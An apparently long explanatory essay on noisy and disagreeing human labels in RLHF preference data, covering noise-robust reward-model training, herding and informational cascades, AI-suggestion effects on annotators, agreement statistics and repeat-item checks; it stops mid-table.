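Pan and colleagues obtained these numbers with Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. They didn't ask the annotators anything. The noise rate is the share of labels that Cleanlab flagged, so it measures how hard the labels are to predict.

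Labels can be hard to predict for reasons other than noise. The first three datasets contain ratings of individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. Yet Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice its 161,000 training comparisons, so they probably split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. If so, many of the flags may be by-products of the split. If an annotator chooses between two excellent toasts, the rejected one is labelled bad, and a classifier that sees only that toast will reasonably call it good, even though the annotator made no mistake. A classifier that had learned nothing could also contradict close to half the labels, so SHP's 47.77% may reflect the classifier's failings as much as the annotators'.

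Even a perfect classifier could not separate noise from disagreement. If 70% of annotators sincerely prefer response A and 30% prefer B, the best prediction for every label is A, which contradicts 30% of the labels. The same is true if everyone who looks at the responses prefers A but 60% of the labels are coin flips, because on average half of the flips land on B. A low rate of contradicted labels doesn't prove that the labels are good either. One language model produced all of UltraFeedback's labels, and they may be easy for another model to predict whether or not people would agree with them.

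### Training methods that allow for noise

The simplest of several methods for training good reward models on noisy labels is to drop the labels that fit worst. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. Each selects the 70% to 80% of every batch that it predicts best, and the other trains on that selection, because a single model that chose its own data would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. On HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels artificially flipped, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%. Of the 40% of pairs that fit worst, 83% had flipped labels.

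This filter would treat sincere minority answers much like random ones. Zhang and colleagues found a badly fitting pair in the original HH-RLHF data where the user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery and the annotator chose burglary tips over a polite deflection. The choice may have been careless, but an annotator who had to pick the more "helpful" response could have meant it. They report that language models trained with the best-fitting half of the data beat those trained with all of it, but GPT-4 judged the comparison, so the result shows that the filter suits GPT-4's standards.

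Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, takes more account of the content of the responses. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches the labelled examples to the reward model's predictions, and the difference is larger if the texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. It leaves the examples with the largest differences unmatched, which removes labels that conflict with the predictions for similar texts. After Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of HelpSteer's labels, the method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063.

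SelectiveRM needs no clean labels, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that texts with similar meanings deserve similar scores, although changing one word can determine whether a toast is funny. The second is that the developer knows roughly how many labels to discard. Pan and colleagues take that number from Cleanlab, so on HH-RLHF their rule would discard 39% of the data, including any sincere minority labels that Cleanlab wrongly flagged as noise.

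The most recent method keeps every label and tries to correct for the errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each item: μ, the chance that a truly good response received a bad label, and ν, the chance of the opposite. These give

P(good label) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν

If both error rates equal e/2, this is the dilution formula. A developer who knows e can then calculate the sincere share as p = (p′ − e/2)/(1 − e). In the opening example, this gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8.

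It is hard to estimate e, because a 68% share could come from a sincere share of 68% with no guessing, 80% with 40% guessing, or 100% with 64% guessing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels alone generally cannot reveal the error rates, so CleanRM also needs a small set of clean labels. In their experiments, they set aside 5% of the original labels as clean and added errors to the rest. They then used optimal transport to find error rates that would make the corrected labels resemble the clean ones. On HelpSteer, this cut the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.059. The language models they trained with the reward model also improved. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, one model's share of safe responses rose from 66.5% to 79.4%.

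These gains occur on questions where most people would agree if they paid attention, but not on "dog or cat?" or "realism or liberalism?", where people split evenly. When p = ½, the dilution formula gives p′ = ½ for every value of e, so reversing the dilution doesn't change the split either.

Researchers can't use clean labels to measure the guessing rate on such questions, because questions of taste have no correct answers and a majority vote among more annotators would be another near-tie. The guessing rate on questions with known answers, such as the one about the coloured balls, may be different.

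CleanRM avoids the problem by assuming that each item has one true preference. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with a pair of responses, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They describe both as appropriate and say that neither quality always matters more, but they still define the true preference as the one for practical help. The method therefore treats a sincere preference for reassurance as an error. Even if half the annotators preferred reassurance, the method could not represent the split as a difference in taste.

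## Herding and other errors that annotators share

Random answers narrow response A's lead over response B but do not systematically put B ahead, because guessers err in both directions. Other errors consistently favor one response. In herding, for example, annotators answer according to what others have said, or will probably say, instead of using their own judgement. If enough annotators pick B because they think it is the popular choice, B can win a comparison that most of them would have given to A.

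In the counts, herding looks just like consensus. Suppose that 80% of annotators choose wedding toast A over toast B. The possible reasons differ in what would have changed the result:

| Why people chose A | What would have changed their answers |
|---|---|
| Honest consensus: they find A funnier | Making A less funny |
| Herding: they think others favour A | Telling them that others favour B |
| Shared surface cue: A is longer, or comes first | Lengthening B, or putting it first |
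| Random answering | Nothing (and coin flips alone would rarely give 80%) |

The categories can overlap. An annotator who sees that her colleagues all chose A may reread it, notice a joke she had missed and change her mind. Her label still reflects what she thinks of the toast, but it is no longer independent of her colleagues' labels.

An annotator who herds may be copying an opinion on her screen, such as a running vote count or a colleague's label. Hiding the display prevents this, but it doesn't help if she is guessing what a reviewer or the majority will want. A developer gives her a reason to guess what its researchers would choose if it keeps only the annotators who agree with them, as OpenAI did in the pipeline that Casper and colleagues describe. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) mentions an economic model of the same problem, in which people herd because they earn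 rewards for convincing an employer that they are right.

People are not especially good at such guesses. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game that showed players two images from Reddit and asked which they preferred and which had received more votes. Players identified the more popular image only about 60% of the time. Annotators who try to match the majority may therefore choose a response that the majority does not prefer.

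### How sensible people stop adding information

People can copy each other without being lazy or pressured. Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that hint, which cancels her own and leaves the 51% chance, so she goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

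*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade, in which people find it best to follow those before them, whatever their own information suggests. Its model shows how often a cascade leads to the wrong choice. Suppose that one of two toasts really is better, that each annotator's own impression is right 60% of the time, and that annotators choose in turn and see all the earlier choices.

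The first annotator follows her impression. The second does the same if her impression agrees with the first choice, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is balanced. Suppose both chose A, but the third annotator's impression favours B. If A is better, the chance of two A choices was 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. If B is better, it was 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. She multiplies each figure by the chance of her own impression, which gives 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 for A and 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 for B. A is still more likely to be the better toast, with a probability of 53%, so she chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

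If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third annotator is in the same position as the first. After two people, there is a 48% chance of a cascade on the better toast, a 28% chance of one on the worse toast and a 24% chance of neither. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. In the long run, the group settles on the worse toast 0.28/0.76 = 37% of the time, which is barely better than the 40% error rate of a single annotator working alone. If 101 annotators judged independently, their majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

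Every annotator in the queue acted reasonably, since following the others slightly improved her own chance of being right. But annotators who came later learned nothing from her choice. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality" and notes that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that the problem also goes away if later people can see earlier people's private information as well as their choices, because a long enough run of contrary evidence then reverses the herd. An annotation tool could get much of this benefit by making annotators record their own judgement before it shows them anyone else's.

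Both models assume that one option is better for everybody, so they fit subjective questions imperfectly. An annotator who thinks humour is a matter of taste learns little about her own taste from a stranger's vote. She has more reason to follow the stranger if she thinks "which response is better?" has a hidden correct answer, and she may well think so if a reviewer marks her work.

### What shared errors do to the scores

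Suppose that 60% of people prefer A, but a quarter of annotators pick B regardless because they think it is more popular. A's share of the labels is then 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the Bradley-Terry difference goes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.20 in B's. Collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in this wrong order. If the same quarter had chosen at random, A would have received 57.5% of the labels. When a share p of people sincerely prefer A, herding on B reverses the order if more than 1 − 1/(2p) of annotators do it. That threshold is 9% if p is 55%, 17% if p is 60% and 38% if p is 80%.

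Herding on A would keep the order but exaggerate the score difference. A's share would be 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and the difference would be 0.85, about twice the sincere one.

Whether an early mistake lasts depends on how annotators copy. If each member of the herding quarter copies one earlier label at random, and A's overall share is x, they add 0.25x to the 0.45 from sincere annotators. Solving x = 0.45 + 0.25x gives x = 0.6, the same share as among sincere annotators, so an early mistake fades. If they instead copy whichever response is ahead, either A stays ahead with 70% or B stays ahead with 55%, depending on the early labels.

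Models of online ratings give similar results. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* that if raters only partly follow past ratings, the average still converges on the true one, but more slowly. For a product whose true average is 4.36 stars, one early 1-star rating permanently distorts the average only if all later raters purely copy past ratings.

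Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that this self-correction can fail if people with some opinions are more easily influenced than people with others. In their mathematical model, each person's rating is a weighted average of her own opinion and the displayed average. Suppose that half the raters would give a toast 10 out of 10 and ignore the display, while the other half would give it 5 but move halfway towards the displayed average. The true mean is 7.5, but the displayed average settles at 8.33, however many people rate. If everyone moved halfway, it would settle at 7.5. The model can also have two stable averages when opinions are polarised and people give less weight to a displayed rating that is far from their own. These results are theoretical and don't show how often such distortions occur in practice.

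Errors can also be correlated without always favouring the same response. Annotators at one company might hear the same briefing and all lean towards formal toasts one week and informal ones the next. Each extra label then adds less information than an independent one would. If r is the correlation between any two annotators' errors, n labels carry the weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.05, 100 labels carry the weight of about 17, and the typical chance error in A's share rises from 5 percentage points to 12. However many labels the developer buys, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 20 here.

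*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are as informative as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators who compare model responses. The formula describes only the loss of precision and does not correct a constant lean such as the one towards B.

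Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair of responses, but shared errors can still distort a reward model because it combines evidence from thousands of pairs. If annotators lean towards the same feature in many of those pairs, the model will learn to reward that feature.

### Experiments with displayed ratings

If a response wins most of its first ten votes and most of the next hundred, later voters may have followed the earlier ones, or the response may be better. To show herding, researchers need to know how the later voters would have voted if the early votes had been different.

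The most direct way to test whether early ratings influence later ones is to change the early ratings at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this for five months on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial first vote. An up-vote made readers 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A down-vote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed it while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers found little sign that the fake votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter, which suggests that some readers did change their votes.

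These are relative increases in a setting where people rarely vote. According to UPI (2013), readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, or about 3% of the time. Readers with no strong opinion can move on, but annotators usually have to choose, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 14,341 people 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier people in their world had downloaded each song. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among participants who saw only the names. Different songs also became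 hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others. Listing the songs in order of popularity, instead of at random, made success more unequal and less predictable.

An observer who saw only one world would have found that people agreed strongly about music, and comparing two worlds would have shown that part of this agreement was accidental. However, participants also chose which songs to hear, and the download counts may have influenced that choice more than how they judged the songs. Annotators, by contrast, read both responses regardless of what others thought of them.

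Salganik and Watts later showed participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they report that for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

Where researchers can't alter the ratings, they can look for cases in which chance did it for them. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, matched beers across two rating websites and looked for those whose first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. The beer was the same, so its quality could not explain any difference in later ratings. On the site with the high first rating, the second rating was about half a standard deviation higher. Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the long-run average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher. (That average seems to include the first rating itself, which would account for a little of the gap.)

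The comparison works only if chance determined which site gave a beer the higher first rating. If one site's users simply like stout more, both the first and the later ratings of stouts will be higher there. Only 254 beers had such opposite first ratings, too few to rule this out. All five Russian imperial stouts started higher on one site, and eight of ten double IPAs started higher on the other. The evidence is stronger for beers whose first ratings differed less. There were thousands of these, and in the common styles the higher first ratings were split fairly evenly between the sites. The second ratings still differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

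Glenski and colleagues used their game to test how much information remains in public votes. They collected 20,674 private preferences on 400 pairs of Reddit images, about 50 per pair. Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in only 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Herding is only one possible cause of the mismatch, since the time of posting also affects a Reddit score and the players' tastes may have differed from those of the original voters.

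### AI suggestions and shared misunderstandings

The results from websites apply to AI training only if annotators can see what others think, and often they can't. PRISM's annotators rated responses in their own conversations and had no vote count to copy. Annotators are more likely to get a shared opinion from an AI system that suggests the answer than from each other.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how such suggestions affected a subjective task other than comparing responses. Their 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations and marked which themes applied. The main experiment used 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups also saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4. A majority of annotators chose 40% of the suggested themes when the suggestions were hidden, and between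 81% and 87% when they were visible, depending on how the screen presented them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested themes without help and on 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to contain. Unaided majorities found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions found this in 19. If a developer graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the unaided ones, the same model's score would rise from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

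Some of this may be legitimate help. With 20 themes to consider, annotators will overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them of one that applies. But annotators accepted the same suggestions more or less often depending on how the suggestions were presented, which is hard to explain by the suggestions' merits. The annotators were not obviously careless either, since with suggestions they worked no faster, failed the comprehension checks about as often as without them, and felt more confident in their answers.

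Even when a task shows no suggestions, an annotator could introduce the same influence by asking a chatbot which response is better. If many annotators consulted the same chatbot, their labels would share its errors, and the developer could not prevent this by removing suggestions from the task.

A task with known answers can show whether people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions count. A majority vote would therefore have confirmed the figures that broke the rule.

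A shared misunderstanding of the rules explains this result and the result on another item better than deference to the AI does. In that other item's table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who had misunderstood the rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People who were deferring to the AI would have accepted it. The misunderstanding would have produced agreement on the wrong answer even if nobody had seen a suggestion.

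Beck and colleagues do find some signs of deference. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed an earlier survey, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion also rejected fewer, presumably because accepting was less work. This is another shared bias that doesn't involve copying. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

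### Surface cues and working conditions

Annotators can also make the same error because they react to the same feature. If many of them pick whichever response comes first, the developer can show the responses in random order. Each response then comes first half the time, so these picks are equivalent to random answers. Random ordering doesn't correct for a shared preference for length or formatting, because those are part of the response itself.

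*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Software converts the difference between two responses into a small set of features, about four of which apply to any pair, and a language model describes each feature in words. These features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting which response people preferred.

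Some of the features concern form more than substance. On the voting site Arena, among responses of equal length, those with formatting such as headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Movva and colleagues point out that such correlations do not prove the feature caused the choice. Better responses may also be better formatted, or readers may sincerely prefer a layout that is easier to scan. When annotators in one of the datasets explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features present, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that were absent, which suggests that people often know what they are responding to. A developer could test whether formatting works as a surface cue by showing annotators the same text with and without headings, and then checking whether headings can make a worse answer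 beat a better one.

The preferences also vary between datasets. Arena voters disliked refusals, which had a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. Annotators within each dataset may agree because they share instructions, a type of request or a reason for taking part. A reward model trained on only one dataset would learn that local agreement as a general preference.

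Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators' state of mind could have a similar effect. They hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of labels came from annotators in that state, and the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall share of labels favouring it would rise by 3 points. For a pair that would otherwise split annotators evenly, the reward model would then score the comforting response 0.12 higher than the other. This could happen without annotators influencing each other, and comparing their labels would not reveal it if they all worked under the same conditions.

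So far this is a proposal for an audit, not a finding. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured its effect on preference labels. A developer with timestamps and annotator identities could check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing requests. If preferences stayed stable after controlling for topic, model and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis would lose support.

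## Agreement with others and with oneself

A developer without an answer key can give several annotators the same items and check whether they agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 responses "safe" and 10 "unsafe", and they agree on 90 of them (85 safe and 5 unsafe). If each had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the responses on average.

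Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For these two annotators, kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If each annotator had marked half the responses unsafe, the same 90% agreement would have given 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. Kappa can therefore be low when one label is rare, even if the annotators seldom disagree, an effect statisticians call the kappa paradox.

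Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, instead of from each annotator's labels separately. In this example it comes to 0.45. Alpha works with any number of annotators, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises against percent agreement and recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators and alpha when not everyone sees every item.

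Many journals expect a kappa or alpha of at least 0.6, but subjective tasks often fall short of that. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparing versions of a product. Agreement on preference data is similarly low. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students compared 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students per pair. The two made the same choice (first response, second response or no preference) 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40.

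### Why agreement cannot tell taste from guessing

When half a group prefers dogs and half prefers cats, two members picked at random agree half the time, as do two people who answer by tossing coins. If chance agreement is 50%, agreement corrected for chance is 0 in both cases.

If a share p of the group chooses A, two members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the corrected figure is (2p − 1)². When 90% choose A, the corrected figure is 0.64, whether they judged for themselves or copied others. If everyone copies the same answer, it is 1. A developer who kept only the questions with high agreement would therefore also keep answers that people had copied.

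The 50% chance agreement in this calculation has to come from the other questions in the dataset. For kappa, Wong and colleagues define expected disagreement as the disagreement between one annotator's label on an item and another annotator's label on any item in the dataset. If the dataset had only one item, expected and observed disagreement would be equal, and kappa would be 0 even with a 90% majority. With thousands of comparisons, each showing its two responses in random order, annotators will choose the first response about half the time overall, so chance agreement is near 50%.

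The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues cite become 0.26 to 0.54 after this correction. The low end could mean that annotators sincerely split about 75/25 on every pair, or that they guess on half the labels and would all agree if they paid attention.

High agreement can also be a bad sign. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting their coders to agree. The coders agreed, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators relabel a random part of a dataset. If the original annotators agree with one another much more than the trusted ones do, they may have colluded, or the instructions may have been too simple for the task.

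### Agreement within and between groups

An average over all pairs of annotators hides any pattern in who disagrees with whom. In the invented pet survey, 70% of people who had owned a dog chose "dog", compared with 30% of the others. Two past owners therefore agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a past owner and someone who has never owned a dog agree only 42% of the time. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, both figures would be 50%. Comparing agreement within and between groups can therefore show that an evenly split population is not just guessing.

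Wong and colleagues built a version of kappa for this purpose, called cross-kappa, which uses the same formula but takes the two labels in each pair from different groups. They applied it to four million judgements of facial expressions, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same videos and the same form.

| Emotion | Groups compared | Kappa within each | Cross-kappa |
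|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 |

People in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across the two cities as within them. On contentment, people within each city agreed fairly consistently, but the views in the two cities had nothing in common. Random answers can't produce that result, because people who guess don't agree with others in their own city either. Perhaps people in the two cities associate the word "contentment" with different expressions.

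Agreement about awe was poor everywhere, which limits how high cross-kappa can go. Wong and colleagues adjust for this by dividing cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two groups' own kappas. For awe, the result is 0.08/0.12, or 0.69 using the unrounded values. This suggests that people in the two cities have a similar, though weak, idea of what awe looks like.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) look for such patterns among people of different ages, genders and backgrounds. Their Group Association Index divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. The index is 1 if the grouping makes no difference and higher if members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a value could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculate the index each time.

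They first tried the index on DICES-350, in which 104 people in the United States judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. White men, however, had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, for an index of 1.26. Asian women had alphas of 0.073 and 0.134, for an index of 0.54. Region mattered much more in a second dataset, where more than 4,000 people in eight world regions rated how offensive social media comments were. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America.

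An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the group contains smaller groups with different views. Guessing could also lower the index. If a share e of a group's labels are guesses, its chance-corrected agreement with careful outsiders is multiplied by about 1 − e. Agreement inside the group is multiplied by about (1 − e)², because either member of a pair may be guessing. A group that has the same views as everyone else but guesses 30% of the time would have an index of about 0.7. By the same reasoning, an unusually careful group can score above 1.

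The researchers excluded 19 people whom the dataset's creators had judged unreliable, but the remaining sample included only nine Asian women, and the result for that group was not significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement with causes such as poor training.

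With these measures, herding can also look like a difference in taste. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, participants were randomly assigned to "worlds" in which different songs became hits. They would have agreed more within worlds than between them, although their tastes were the same on average. A developer can also compare only the groups she thought to record. If dog lovers and cat lovers are equally common in every age group, gender and region, comparing those groups will not reveal the difference between them.

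### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Disagreement among annotators would matter less if experts could settle it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could, using three certified psychiatrists and 360 responses to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. Four language models each wrote 90 of the responses. After 90 minutes of practising with the rubric and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists each rated every response on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

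The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Scale | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
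| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All ratings together | 0.269 | 0.147 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning ADHD. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for ADHD.

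The cause of the disagreement is fairly clear on the boundaries scale, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater A's ratings averaged 3.8, compared with 2.1 for Rater C. Because the two disagreed on principle, averaging their ratings produces a score that neither would defend.

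Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but differences in raters' scoring habits alone could produce it. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, because two scores drawn at random from both raters' combined scores would match about half the time, while their scores for the same response would never match. Neither rater's scores would depend on the responses. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for each rater's habits, would be 0.

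A constant difference in strictness between raters doesn't affect preference data, where they compare two responses. A strict rater who gives the responses 3 and 2 and a lenient one who gives them 5 and 4 would both choose the first. The low figures in the table therefore don't show that the psychiatrists would have disagreed as much about which response was better. Comparison creates a different problem for Rater C, who gave both responses the same score in at least 84% of possible pairs. If Rater C had been forced to choose based on boundaries alone, many of the choices might have been close to guesses.

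The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists held different standards, but they can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from inconsistency. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have agreed with their own ratings a week later.

### Checking annotators against an expert or against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two checks mathematically. In its model, an annotator answers a share h of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, so h is 1 minus her random-answer rate. The developer wants to estimate h.

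One option is to have an expert label the same items. Suppose a careful annotator would choose response A with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability q. Allowing for the coin tosses, the annotator chooses A with probability ½ + h(p − ½). The probability that she and the expert agree is then

½ + 2h(p − ½)(q − ½)

Let c be the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all items. It measures how strongly the two people's preferences point the same way, and the formula becomes

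P(agrees with the expert) = ½ + ch/2

If p and q are both 0.8, c is 0.36. If careful annotators split evenly, as on "dog or cat?", c is 0 and comparing annotators with an expert can't show who was careful. The choice of expert also matters, since an annotator who shared Rater A's view of boundaries would look careless if Rater C were the expert.

The other option is to show the annotator some of the same items again. If she tossed a coin the first time, her second label matches it half the time. If she took care, it matches with probability 1 − d/2, where d measures how much she wavers despite taking care. Together these give

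P(agrees with herself) = (1 − h)/2 + h(1 − d/2) = ½ + h(1 − d)/2

Suppose c is 0.2 and d is 0.1. If an annotator goes from judging 80% of the items carefully to judging all of them carefully, her agreement with the expert rises only from 0.58 to 0.60, but her agreement with herself rises from 0.86 to 0.95. The developer needs about 2,400 expert checks for the first increase to be twice the typical chance error, but only about 60 repeated items for the second.

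A better expert check could give more weight to items on which one response is clearly better. Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest error rates that any such test could achieve, even if the developer knew the true preference probability for every item. On three of four datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the test would still need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator to keep error rates reasonably low. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because its preferences are mostly clear. Liu and colleagues point out that if annotators label 1,000 items a week, an expert who checked several hundred of them for each annotator might as well do the labelling.

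The advantage of repeated items follows largely from the assumption that d is small. Liu and colleagues simulated the repeats from the formula rather than asking anyone to label an item twice, with preference probabilities from reward models, GPT-4's scores or averaged attribute ratings. In their later simulations they mostly set d to 0.02 and tried values up to 0.20.

The experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev suggests that d could be larger. Their students also rated the same responses one at a time, on a different occasion. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched her direct choices only 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.50. Many of the mismatches involved ties, and outright reversals made up 12%, compared with 19% between different students. The change of format, rather than wavering, may explain some of the mismatches. But if the students took care on every item, a kappa of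 0.50 would correspond to a d of about 0.5.

Self-agreement can't separate wavering from carelessness, because it depends only on the product h(1 − d). An annotator whose labels match 86% of the time might take care on 80% of items, with d = 0.1, or on all of them, with d = 0.28. Liu and colleagues argue that their check, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on how evenly the population is split. This is true when the split is between people with firm and opposite tastes, like dog lovers and cat lovers, but not when each person is torn. If an annotator would choose A 60% of the time, two careful labels match only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. One of the paper's examples of a hard choice is between two similar summaries of the history of the bed, and probably few people have a firm preference between them.

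The model also assumes that whether an annotator takes care depends on the item, so an annotator who was careful the first time will be careful again on the repeat. If her attention instead varies with tiredness, both labels are careful on only a share h² of the repeats. An annotator with h = 0.8 would then match herself 79% of the time instead of 86%, and the formula would give an estimate of 0.64 for h.

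### Who passes a repeat test

Despite these problems, repeated items can separate two groups that agreement between people cannot. Dog lovers and cat lovers will nearly always repeat their answers, while people who toss coins will do so half the time. The difficulty is that annotators can repeat themselves for reasons other than having a preference, and can change their answers for good reasons. The following invented cases show what a developer would conclude if she assumed that d was 0.1:

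| Annotator | Labels that match | Estimated care | Actual care |
|---|---|---|---|
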